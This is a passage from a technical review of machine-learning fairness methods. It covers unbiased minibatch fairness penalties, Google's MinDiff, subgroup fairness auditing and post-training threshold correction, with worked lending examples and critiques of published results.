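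Batches with only a few members of the group cause a subtler problem. For a squared gap between average scores, the average over many batches is

true gap² + V_A / n_A + V_B / n_B

where V is the variance of scores within a group and n is the number of its members in the batch. Suppose the scores in the rare group have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one member in the batch, the extra term for that group is 0.09, as much as a real gap of 30 points would add. With four members it is 0.0225, equivalent to 15 points.

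This error does not average out over training. The model can reduce the extra term by giving everyone in the rare group similar scores, so the penalty makes predictions less informative for the people it should protect. MMD has a similar bias when its within-group averages include each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that the penalty it studies is biased when computed from a sample, and removes the bias with correction terms and batches of random size.

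Lowy and colleagues remove the bias by rewriting the penalty. The idea is easiest to see for a squared gap, which can be written as

g² = maximum over v of (2vg − v²)

The maximum is at v = g. For a fixed v, the expression contains g but not g², and g is an average of one term per person once the group sizes in the full data are known. Even a batch of one person therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the expression. The algorithm stores v between batches. On each batch, it adjusts v to raise the expression and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss. FERMI uses a matrix in place of v, with an entry for each combination of group and class. Lowy and colleagues prove that it converges with any batch size, though only to a point where the objective is nearly flat, which may not be the best model. *f-FERM* (2023) extends the approach to a family of related measures.

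In tests with logistic regression on Adult, FERMI did almost as well with batches of four people as with the full data. With batches of one, none of the rival methods beat a naive baseline that replaces a random share of the predictions with the most common answer. FERMI also performed only slightly worse when Lowy and colleagues hid the sex of a random 90% of the people, leaving it known for about 3,000.

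A fairness penalty can fail when group membership is recorded for too few training examples. *FRAPPE* (2023) reports an experiment on Adult with an MMD penalty and sex recorded for only 0.1% of the training data, a few dozen people. The gap in false positive rates disappeared on the training data while it kept growing on the test data, a problem that correcting for batch size cannot fix.

*FairBatch* (2020) avoids a penalty altogether by changing how often each group appears in the batches, which amounts to reweighting the training loss.

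### Two penalties in production at Google

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google classifier that predicts whether an item, such as a piece of content, breaks a product's policy. Google takes adverse action against items that score above a threshold, so a false positive harms a user who did nothing wrong. Few users had disclosed their demographic group, and the classifier could not use this information when making decisions.

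The original linear model wrongly flagged items from one group, Group 1, 5.3 times as often as other items. Part of the difference arose because this group had more borderline items, about which human raters were unsure. In later comparisons, which appear to allow for this, the ratio started at 2.62:

| Model | Ratio of false positive rates, Group 1 to others |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.44 |
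| The network with an adversary | 1.04 |
| The network with a correlation penalty | 1.05 |

The correlation penalty is the absolute correlation between score and group among items that follow the policy. It performed as well as the adversary and was more stable in training, which matters to engineers who regularly retrain a model. But most of the improvement came from replacing the linear model, before any fairness term was added.

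Adding a second correlation penalty, for Group 2, reduced that group's ratio to 1.11 without lowering its false positive rate. The classifier must therefore have wrongly flagged more items from everyone else, which is levelling down. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that improving the group's accuracy, and not just narrowing the gap, remains to be done. They withheld the actual error rates as sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how many users these changes affected.

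Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, named this framework MinDiff and replaced correlation with MMD. On the Adult dataset, their network without a penalty was 84.5% accurate and had a 12-point gap in false positive rates. The correlation penalty never brought the gap below 2 points, and getting it that low reduced accuracy to about 65%, which is worse than predicting a low income for everybody. MMD brought the gap below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. Prost and colleagues suggest that correlation matches only the mean and variance of the two groups' scores, but zero correlation with a two-valued attribute equalises only the means.

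Prost and colleagues also tested MMD on two Google systems. In a classifier, the ratio of false positive rates was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with MMD, which is still a large disparity. In a recommender, they compared how often the system ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one for items inside and outside a subgroup. The correlation penalty cut the gap by 60%, and MMD cut what remained by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original. They report that neither change harmed overall performance.

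Neither paper names the products, so outsiders cannot check whether those products still use the penalties. Researchers still use MinDiff as a baseline, and *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends it to more than two groups by matching each group to the overall distribution.

Adding a distance penalty does not always reduce the distance between groups. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) re-examined a method that adds such a penalty to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In a version that used MMD with penalty weights of 200 and 500, the distances between groups did not differ significantly from those without the penalty. Developers should therefore check that the value of the penalty has fallen before attributing any improvement to it.

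### The Cauchy-Schwarz regulariser

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty built from the same three averages as MMD:

U = log(average k within Group A) + log(average k within Group B) − 2 × log(average k between the groups)

MMD measures the distance between two points that represent the groups' distributions, while this penalty depends only on the angle between them, measured at the origin. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the penalty less sensitive to differences in scale.

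They tested it on Adult, COMPAS, two census tasks (predicting income and travel time) and CelebA photographs, with two sensitive attributes each, which makes ten comparisons. Each result is an average over ten runs. On Adult with sex as the attribute, the results were:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in selection rate | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
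| Gap in average probability | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The new penalty reduced the gaps in both selection rate and true positive rate, while the other four reduced the first but widened the second. Across the ten comparisons, the new penalty gave the smallest gap in true positive rate nine times and the smallest gap in selection rate five times. However, it sometimes lowered accuracy sharply. On CelebA with gender as the attribute, accuracy fell from 78% to 65%, and it was about as low with the other penalties.

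The Adult result also has a drawback that the table does not show. A smaller share of women than of men in Adult earn above the threshold, so if the selection rates and true positive rates are both nearly equal, the classifier must wrongly predict a high income for a larger share of low-earning women than of low-earning men. Liu and colleagues define their MMD penalty on the network's internal representation instead of its scores, so the MMD row does not test MinDiff.

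Their theoretical argument is weak. They prove that, for bell-shaped distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz measure is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity behind mutual information, and call it a tighter bound. But being smaller doesn't make a penalty better, since halving any penalty also makes it smaller. The inequality guarantees that the Cauchy-Schwarz measure is small when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is small. A developer who minimises the Cauchy-Schwarz measure needs the reverse, a guarantee that the gap is small when that measure is small.

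The additional experiments on Adult are harder to explain. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, accuracy was 84.7% in one experiment and 24.8% in another. A classifier that predicted a high income for everybody would score 24.8%, and its gaps would also be small. With a width of 10, which Liu and colleagues say they used for the main results, the gap in selection rate was 20.3 points, more than with no penalty. One would expect the penalty to have little effect at that width if the kernel compares predicted probabilities, as in their formula, because it cannot then exceed 0.01 however different the groups are, and the weight that gave the smallest gap in selection rate in their sensitivity test on Adult was only 0.05. Some other setting must have produced the figures in the table, and until someone reproduces them they are weak grounds for preferring this penalty to MMD.

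## Many sensitive attributes and their combinations

A lender usually has to consider several sensitive attributes at once, such as sex, race and age. Five yes-or-no attributes divide applicants into 32 groups, one for each combination of values, with 496 gaps between pairs of groups. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) distinguishes several ways of defining the groups, and the number of groups depends heavily on which definition is used.

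| How to define the groups | Example | Groups with five attributes | Groups with ten attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | Women | 10 | 20 |
| All attributes at once | Black women over 40 with a disability and a foreign passport | 32 | 1,024 |
| Any selection of attributes | Black women | 243 | 59,049 |

(The last row counts everyone together as one of the groups.)

Comparing each full combination with a single reference group reduces the 496 gaps to 31. Demographic parity needs two constraints per gap, so it then takes 62 constraints. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) recommends this design because the number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of groups, but the number of groups doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute. Two groups can also differ by up to twice the tolerance, as they can when each group is compared with the overall rate.

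### Parity for each attribute but not for combinations

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four groups of equal size, in which a classifier approves Black men and white women and refuses everyone else.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

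A lender can satisfy demographic parity exactly for sex and for race and still refuse every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

Yang and colleagues prove that limiting the gaps for every full combination of attributes also limits them for each attribute alone, but not the reverse. For example, the selection rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so if every full combination is within 5 percentage points of the overall rate, women as a whole must be too.

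Real classifiers are seldom as extreme as the one in the table. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several remedies on US census data. In 69.9% of the cases where a remedy narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point, either the corresponding gap between combinations of race and sex widened by at least a point or accuracy in the worst combination fell by at least half a point.

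The baseline for that figure is 55.0%, the rate at which rerunning the ordinary model with a different random seed produced the same pattern. The worst result among many small groups varies a lot by chance. Without one method, which sets separate thresholds after training, the figure was 46.9%, below the baseline. Tomar's results therefore give little reason to think that narrowing a single-attribute gap usually harms groups defined by combinations of attributes, though it may still leave large gaps between them.

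### Choosing the attributes after training

The word "flexible" has two meanings in this field. Zafar and colleagues use it to mean that a developer can tighten or loosen the limit on the covariance between group and score. In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) use it to mean that a developer can decide after training which sensitive attributes to be fair about.

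Their method trains an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder reconstructs the record from it. The code has a non-sensitive part, z, and a sensitive part, b, with one number bⱼ for each sensitive attribute aⱼ. Training maximises

average of [log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b)] − γ KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) Π q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

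where p stands for the decoder's probabilities and the chosen prior, q for the distribution of codes, and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The four terms do the following:

- Reconstruction, log p(x | z, b), rewards codes from which the decoder can recover the record.
- Predictiveness, weighted by α, rewards each bⱼ for predicting its own attribute.
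- Disentanglement, weighted by γ, penalises any dependence between z and the numbers in b, or among those numbers.
- The prior term keeps the codes close to a simple standard distribution.

To estimate the disentanglement term, Creager and colleagues train an adversary to tell real codes from shuffled ones, which combine one person's z with other people's values of b. If even a strong adversary can do no better than chance, the parts are independent. Shuffling all the parts at once lets the adversary detect dependence that testing each pair separately would miss. In the lender's table, for example, a number recording whether someone is a Black man or a white woman is independent of sex and of race, but it reveals a lot about the combination.

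After the encoder is trained, a developer who wants demographic parity for sex deletes the number for sex from the code, or replaces it with random noise, and trains a classifier on the rest. For combinations of sex and race, the developer deletes both numbers. The encoder needs the sensitive attributes only during its own training.

Creager and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each time training a new classifier on the modified codes to predict a label that the encoder had not seen:

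- DSprites contains synthetic 64 × 64 images of white shapes. They resampled it so that shape correlated with horizontal position, and then predicted position with shape as the sensitive attribute. Other autoencoders could not lower the gap in selection rate by more than about 5 percentage points. The new method almost eliminated it with very little loss of accuracy.
- Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict violent crime, and the sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, the average income of Black residents and the share of people who speak English poorly. The new method was generally more accurate than the others, but it did not win on every combination.
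- On the CelebA photographs, the task was to predict heavy makeup, with "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male" as the sensitive attributes. Across three single groups and twelve combinations of two attributes, neither the new method nor the older autoencoder was consistently better. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, the new method found no solution with a small gap.

In a direct check of the DSprites codes, raising α made each sensitive number better at predicting its attribute and made the attribute harder to predict once that number was removed.

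If the remaining code is independent of an attribute, every classifier that uses only this code satisfies demographic parity for that attribute, whatever the task or cutoff. The guarantee covers only demographic parity, not true positive rates or group risks.

Also, the training objective aims to make z independent of bⱼ, which is only a prediction of the attribute, rather than of the attribute itself. Suppose bⱼ matches the attribute for 90% of people. A yes-or-no feature in z can be independent of bⱼ and still be "yes" for 60% of people with the attribute and 40% of those without it. A classifier that approves everyone with a "yes" then has a 20-point gap in approval rates, even after the developer deletes bⱼ.

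When sensitive attributes are correlated, the objective cannot achieve both full predictiveness and full disentanglement. For example, if race and income are correlated, two numbers that predict them perfectly must be correlated too. The three attributes in Communities and Crime had this problem.

For each CelebA image, the encoder draws a code z at random from a distribution. Classifiers trained on the average codes instead of random draws were more accurate but had much larger gaps between groups. Some of the apparent fairness probably came from noise that hid group information without removing it.

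### Subgroup fairness and its auditor

Kearns and colleagues keep the sensitive attributes in view and constrain a large family of subgroups directly. For selection rates, their condition is

P(g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ  for every subgroup g in the family

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. For false positive rates, both the share and the rates count only people with a negative label. The family might contain every combination of attributes, or every set of people whose weighted sum of sensitive attributes exceeds some limit.

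The family of subgroups cannot include every possible set of people. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, so only a perfect one could be fair to every set. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that it is unclear where to stop dividing groups. Six religions, seven races, twenty countries of origin and three sexual orientations already give 2,520 combinations. Kearns and colleagues require the family to be simple enough for the available data to support estimates for every subgroup in it at once, but this statistical condition does not settle which subgroups matter morally.

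Checking thousands of subgroups one by one is slow, so Kearns and colleagues audit the classifier with a learning algorithm trained to predict its decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. In the four-group example, the rule "approve men" predicts 50% of the decisions, no better than guessing. The rule "approve Black men" predicts 75%, so the classifier must treat Black men differently. Their share is 25% and their selection rate is 50 points above the overall rate, so the left side of the condition is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

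Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a classifier for fairness is equivalent to a learning problem known to be hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. Woodworth and colleagues had already shown that training a fair classifier can be hard. The equivalence is also useful in practice, because a standard learning algorithm that can predict a classifier's decisions on a particular dataset can also audit the classifier on that dataset.

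Training is again a game between a learner and a player that sets penalties. Agarwal and colleagues keep a separate multiplier for every constraint, which is impractical when there are a huge number of constraints. Kearns and colleagues instead have the second player, the auditor, find the most unfair subgroup in each round and put the whole penalty on it. The learner then trains against the average of all penalties so far. If both players solve their problems perfectly, one version of the algorithm provably comes close to the best randomised classifier in a polynomial number of rounds. The experiments used a simpler version, with linear regression for both players.

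On Communities and Crime, with 18 sensitive attributes, the task was to identify the 30% of communities with the most violent crime. Predicting low crime everywhere gives 30% error. The trained classifiers ranged from 12% error with a fairness violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), compared the subgroup method with constraints on one attribute at a time. Single-attribute constraints left much larger subgroup violations on three of four datasets, and worked about as well as the subgroup method on the fourth, the law school data. They usually reduced subgroup violations somewhat, except on a dataset of student grades, where the constraints had no clear relation to these violations.

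All these results were measured on the training data. On Adult, the algorithm had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, although it produced useful classifiers along the way. A heuristic auditor can miss the worst subgroup, so Kearns and colleagues ran a check on Communities and Crime with only two sensitive attributes, which let them search a grid of 400 subgroups exhaustively. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 in about 1,300 rounds.

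### What the size weighting gives up

The factor P(g) makes the condition easier to estimate but, like size-weighted norms, weakens protection for small groups. The table shows the largest gap in selection rate that a tolerance of 0.005 allows.

| Subgroup's share of the population | Largest permitted gap from the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points |
| 3.1% (one of 32 equal groups) | 16 points |
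| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% or less | No limit |

If all full combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes are equally common, each contains about 0.1% of the population, so the condition places no limit on any of them. It still constrains larger subgroups, such as Black women of all ages, but is weakest for people who belong to several minorities at once.

It is hard to avoid taking subgroup size into account. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026), which is about clustering rather than classification, gives the example of a subgroup with one member. That person must be in one cluster, so the subgroup's distribution differs greatly from a balanced population whatever the algorithm does. Without weighting by size, this one person could determine the whole objective.

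But a group's share of the population is a poor measure of how much evidence there is about it. A group that makes up 0.4% of the data has 20 members in a sample of 5,000 and 20,000 in a sample of five million. The condition exempts the group in both cases, although 20,000 members are enough to detect even a small gap.

### Constraints on overlapping groups

When the constraints apply to sex and race separately, each person belongs to several constrained groups. Yang and colleagues extend the Lagrangian method of Agarwal and colleagues to this case by adding up the adjustments for each person's groups. If the multipliers lower the penalty for approving a woman by 0.2 mistakes and for approving a Black applicant by 0.3, the penalty for approving a Black woman falls by 0.5. In the four-group example, however, every single-attribute gap is zero, so nothing raises the multipliers and Black women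 get no help.

One version of their algorithm, GroupFair, trains a new classifier in every round. The other, called the plugin version, estimates each person's chance of a positive label once and then changes only the decision rule. With separate constraints for each attribute, both gave much better trade-offs than a penalty on squared gaps, but the plugin version seemed to break the constraints more often on test data. On Adult, the plugin version took 10.5 seconds, compared with 213 for the version that retrains.

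Yang and colleagues also applied size-weighted constraints to every selection of attributes and compared GroupFair with the auditor method. The trade-offs between error and fairness were about the same, but the training times were not:

| Dataset | GroupFair, retraining | GroupFair, plugin | Auditor method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 817 s | 700 s | 2,214 s |
| German credit | 40 s | 13 s | 822 s |
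| Law school | 49 s | 18 s | 1,674 s |

GroupFair is reported to be one to two orders of magnitude faster, which is true for the German credit and law school data, but on Adult it was only about three times as fast. It also lists all the groups in the data before training, which becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows.

### Exact searches and tests of significance

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, replace the heuristic auditor with an exact search. Mixed-integer optimisation handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether a subgroup's definition includes "over 40". A solver finds a classifier, then finds the subgroup with the largest fairness violation under it. If that violation exceeds the tolerance, the solver adds a constraint for the subgroup and repeats both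 steps. Fewer than ten constraints were often enough. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, but when it finishes, no subgroup in the family has a larger violation than the one it found.

They also prove that the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues always identifies the same worst subgroup as a second measure, the difference between a subgroup's share of approved people and its share of refused people. The second measure equals the weighted gap divided by (selection rate × refusal rate). It is 4 times the weighted gap at a selection rate of 50% and about 21 times at 5%, so the same tolerance can be much stricter under the second measure. Because both measures rank subgroups the same way, an exact search under either can still pass over a small group with a very large gap. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that neglecting small groups is a weakness, but see value in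 checking every subgroup that the data can support.

Fairness regularisers can also cover combinations of sensitive attributes. *MIFair* and *APFEx* (2025) both treat each combination of attribute values as a group. Many of these groups are tiny, so penalising their gaps can make the model fit chance differences.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a regulariser called SAFER that mainly penalises the part of a gap that chance cannot easily explain. Roughly, it subtracts 1.96 standard errors from each gap and penalises what remains. It also applies a small penalty to all gaps, because otherwise training stalls when gaps get close to the 1.96-standard-error threshold.

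The experiments compared SAFER against a squared penalty on gaps in true positive rates and against two penalties from the fairret framework. The table shows the lowest log loss (a measure of prediction error) that each method achieved while at least halving the average statistically significant gap.

| Dataset | SAFER | Squared penalty | Better of two fairret penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
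| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| US public health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

SAFER had the lowest loss on every dataset, but its advantage was tiny on some of them, and the comparison used the measure of unfairness that SAFER was designed to reduce. The significance threshold explains only part of the advantage. Removing it had no effect on COMPAS and mattered on Adult only at high penalty weights. On Adult, SAFER benefited more from penalising a smoothed version of the actual decisions, whereas the other methods penalise raw probabilities.

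The threshold mattered most on the German credit dataset, where almost none of the gaps were statistically significant. A strong penalty hardly changed the log loss when the threshold was used, but raised it from about 0.53 to 0.69 when it wasn't. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance also has a log loss of 0.69.

Unlike size weighting, a significance threshold becomes stricter as data accumulate. SAFER largely ignores gaps below about 22 points for a group of 20 people with a selection rate near 50%, and below about 2 points for a group of 2,000. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real gap in a small group can still go uncorrected because there is too little evidence for it.

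## Constraining during training or correcting afterwards

Most of the methods described so far limit gaps between groups during training. A developer can instead train an ordinary model for accuracy and adjust its decisions afterwards, which takes less computation and requires no change to the training software. Knowing the best result that either approach could achieve helps in comparing them.

### The most accurate classifier within a tolerance

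Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying, q, and may use the sensitive attribute in its decisions. Without a parity constraint, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone whose q is above one half.

Now suppose this rule selects Group A too often compared with Group B. Approving an applicant instead of refusing them changes the expected number of right answers by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. As in the Lagrangian method, one more approval also widens the gap by 1/(p_A N) in Group A, where p_A is the group's share of the N applicants, or narrows it by 1/(p_B N) in Group B. With a price t on the gap, an approval is worthwhile in Group A only if 2q − 1 exceeds t/p_A, and in Group B if 2q − 1 exceeds −t/p_B. The lender therefore approves

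in Group A:  q > 1/2 + t/(2p_A)

in Group B:  q > 1/2 − t/(2p_B)

and raises t from zero until the gap is within the tolerance.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that no other classifier within the tolerance is more accurate. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Under the lemma, the way to maximise one total while limiting another is to choose the cases whose contribution to the first exceeds a fixed multiple of their contribution to the second. If many applicants have the same q, the lender may have to choose at random among those on the threshold.

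In this invented example, Group A is 80% of applicants, with chances of repaying spread evenly from 20% to 100%. Group B is the other 20%, with chances spread evenly from 0% to 80%.

| Rule | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Selection rate in A | Selection rate in B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the gap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 28.75% |
| Best rule with a 10-point gap | 0.524 | 0.404 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 29.04% |
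| Best rule with no gap | 0.54 | 0.34 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 29.55% |
| No gap, equal shifts | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 30.00% |

The best rules move Group B's threshold four times as far as Group A's, because Group B is smaller and each approval changes its approval rate four times as much. Moving both thresholds by the same amount also closes the gap but causes more mistakes.

Closing the first 15 points of the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.3 points, and closing the last 10 lowers it by another 0.5. Zeng and colleagues prove that this trade-off curve is always convex for gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. The bulge that keeps a fixed penalty weight from reaching some solutions can therefore appear only when the developer chooses from a restricted set of classifiers.

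Under equal opportunity, approving an applicant affects the true positive rate only if the applicant would repay, so the expected effect on the gap is proportional to q, the probability of repayment. If P_A is the share of all applicants who belong to Group A and would repay, the lender approves a member of Group A when 2q − 1 exceeds t × q/P_A, which means q must exceed 1/(2 − t/P_A).

A developer can reach these thresholds at any stage. Zeng and colleagues do it during training by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently. To get a threshold of 0.54 in Group A, they give approving a defaulter a weight of 0.54 and refusing a repayer a weight of 0.46. In Group B the weights are 0.34 and 0.66. Resampling the training data in matching proportions has the same effect, and so does moving the thresholds of a finished model. With perfect knowledge of the probabilities, it makes no difference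 when the developer intervenes, so the disagreement is about what happens with real models.

### When the attribute is not available for decisions

A lender may have the sensitive attribute in its training data but be unable to use it for new applicants. The best it can do is to estimate r, the chance that someone with these features belongs to Group A. The threshold on q then becomes

1/2 + t × (r − p) / (2p(1 − p))

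where p is Group A's share of the population. Menon and Williamson derived a rule of this kind in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017). At the price that closed the gap in the example, the threshold is 0.54 for someone who certainly belongs to Group A, 0.44 for someone equally likely to belong to either group, and 0.34 for someone who certainly belongs to Group B. If the features reveal everyone's group, the rule is the same as having a threshold for each group.

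Zhang and colleagues' multi-class rule makes the same adjustment for every class and needs a random draw only to break ties. They prove that two versions of the rule, one applied during training and one afterwards, both approach the best possible trade-off as the amount of data grows. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) also finds that both kinds of method can reach the optimum when there are several sensitive attributes.

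At a given tolerance, the best rule that ignores the attribute is never more accurate than the best rule that may use it, because a lender who is allowed to use the attribute can always choose not to.

### Correcting finished predictions

Hardt and colleagues proposed both equalized odds and a method for correcting a model after training in the same paper. The method uses only the model's output and the person's group. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, the correction consists of four probabilities: in each group, the chance of approving someone the model approved and the chance of approving someone it refused. The best values come from solving a small linear program, a standard problem that a computer solves almost instantly.

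For the lender with 1,200 applicants, the true and false positive rates were 90% and 20% in Group A, and 70% and 10% in Group B. The most accurate correction does the following:

- In Group A, it refuses one in five of the people the model approved, at random. The rates fall to 72% and 16%.
- In Group B, it keeps every approval and also approves one in fifteen of the people the model refused, at random. The rates rise to 72% and 16%.

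This satisfies equalized odds exactly, but the number of mistakes rises from 170 to 288. Risk rises in both groups, from 13% to 24.4% in Group A and from 20% to 22% in Group B. Among people who would have repaid, the correction denies loans to 126 more in Group A and gives loans to two more in Group B.

Much of this damage comes from having only yes-or-no decisions to work with. With a score for each applicant, the lender can use a different threshold in each group and refuse the least promising applicants instead of random ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve for each group. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so at each false positive rate, the lower curve limits the true positive rate for both. Bringing the group with the higher curve down to that limit may still require some randomness. Hardt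 and colleagues regard the limit as a useful incentive, since the lender can improve its results only by predicting better for the group it predicts worst. Equal opportunity needs no randomness if the curves are continuous, because one fixed threshold per group is enough.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that correcting afterwards is optimal if the score is each person's true probability of a positive label given all the features and the group. Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds can then be replaced by a rule that uses only the score and the group and has the same error rates in each group. The rule discards an applicant's other features, draws replacements at random from people with the same score and group, and gives the applicant the decision that the classifier would give to those replacements. The error rates stay the same because, among people with the same score and group,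 the features carry no further information about the label.

Correction is still nearly optimal if the score is slightly wrong. If, within each group and label, the share of people above any cutoff differs by at most d between the actual score and the perfect one, correction adds at most 2√2 × d to the lowest achievable loss, for losses between 0 and 1. When d is 2 percentage points, the limit is about 5.7 points, which is a fairly weak guarantee for a classifier that is wrong 15% of the time.

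### A case in which correction fails

Woodworth and colleagues constructed an example in which correcting a classifier after training fails, even though a fair and accurate classifier exists. Half of all people have a positive label. The sensitive attribute matches the label 95% of the time, and a neutral feature matches it 90% of the time. The neutral feature's errors are unrelated to the sensitive attribute, so a classifier that uses only this feature has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

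A classifier trained only for accuracy doesn't use the neutral feature, because when that feature and the group attribute disagree, the attribute is right more often. The classifier therefore approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other.

| Rule | Wrong answers | Gap in true and false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: follow the attribute | 5% | 100 points |
| Correction of that classifier | 50% | 0 |
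| Constrained training: follow the neutral feature | 10% | 0 |

The correction fails because everyone in a group has received the same decision, which leaves group membership as the only basis for treating people differently. Equalized odds rules out different approval rates for the two groups in this case, so the correction can only approve the same share of each at random, which is no better than tossing a coin.

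The example depends on the training having thrown away the probabilities. A model that estimated them would give four different scores:

| | Neutral feature positive | Neutral feature negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group with mostly positive labels | 99% | 68% |
| Group with mostly negative labels | 32% | 1% |

With thresholds of 80% in the top row and 20% in the bottom row, correction would approve exactly the people whose neutral feature is positive and would be wrong 10% of the time, as Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge. Correction works if the first step minimises a strictly convex loss, such as squared error, with no limit on the form of the model. It fails with the hinge loss, which is convex but not strictly convex, because the best hinge-loss classifier again follows the attribute alone.

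Their other example shows that even squared error is not enough if the model has to be simple. A linear model that may use only one input will choose the attribute, because the attribute predicts better than the alternative. The correction has no other information to use. This matters for lenders who want a short scorecard that their staff can understand. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the constraint has to be applied during training, and they propose constrained training followed by a correction on fresh data.

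In both examples, the sensitive attribute predicts the label better than any other feature. Deleting it would have avoided the problem, because the neutral feature is not a proxy for group among people with the same label. Real features usually are proxies of this kind, so deleting the sensitive attribute is seldom enough.

### Testing correction on eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked whether such failures occur in practice. (Hardt co-invented the correction method.) They argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to correction because researchers had usually required it to close the gap completely while allowing other methods some tolerance, and because they had compared methods built on models of different quality.

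Cruz and Hardt dealt with the different tolerances by writing a linear program that corrects a model to any chosen tolerance. For the differences in quality, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained under a fairness constraint and chooses a new threshold for each group to maximise accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's scores would be without the constraint. It can therefore show whether a constrained model looks good only because its underlying scores are better, and correction can then start from those same scores.

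They trained 11,000 models on six datasets in 11 test settings. Five were US census tasks, such as predicting income or employment, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and the sixth was a medical survey of about 49,000. For each setting they combined standard learners with five fairness methods, including both methods of Agarwal and colleagues, and tried 50 random configurations of each combination. They then unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and corrected only that one to a series of tolerances for equalized odds.

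On every dataset, the corrected versions of this single model matched or beat all the others on test data, within 95% confidence intervals. Correction added little to the training time, while the exponentiated-gradient method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

The premises of the counterexample do not hold in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. They corrected scores rather than bare decisions. Their best models all used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is flexible enough to use a large number of features. With this much data, its scores are probably close to the true probabilities. Race is also unlikely to be the best single predictor of income or employment, whereas in the counterexample the protected attribute was the best single predictor of the label.

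Fairness methods can still be useful during training. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may have helped. They advise finding the best scores by any means and then correcting them.

The experiments cover only tabular data, not images or text, and only fairness methods with usable public code. They also provide little evidence about small datasets, since the confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide. Most importantly, correction by group thresholds, unlike the methods of Agarwal and colleagues, requires the sensitive attribute for every new applicant, so a lender who may not use the attribute cannot follow the advice.

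### The dispute over using the attribute

Setting a different threshold for each group reduces disparate impact by explicitly treating people differently because of their group. This can itself be illegal in US employment, because Title VII has forbidden employers since 1991 to use different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes.

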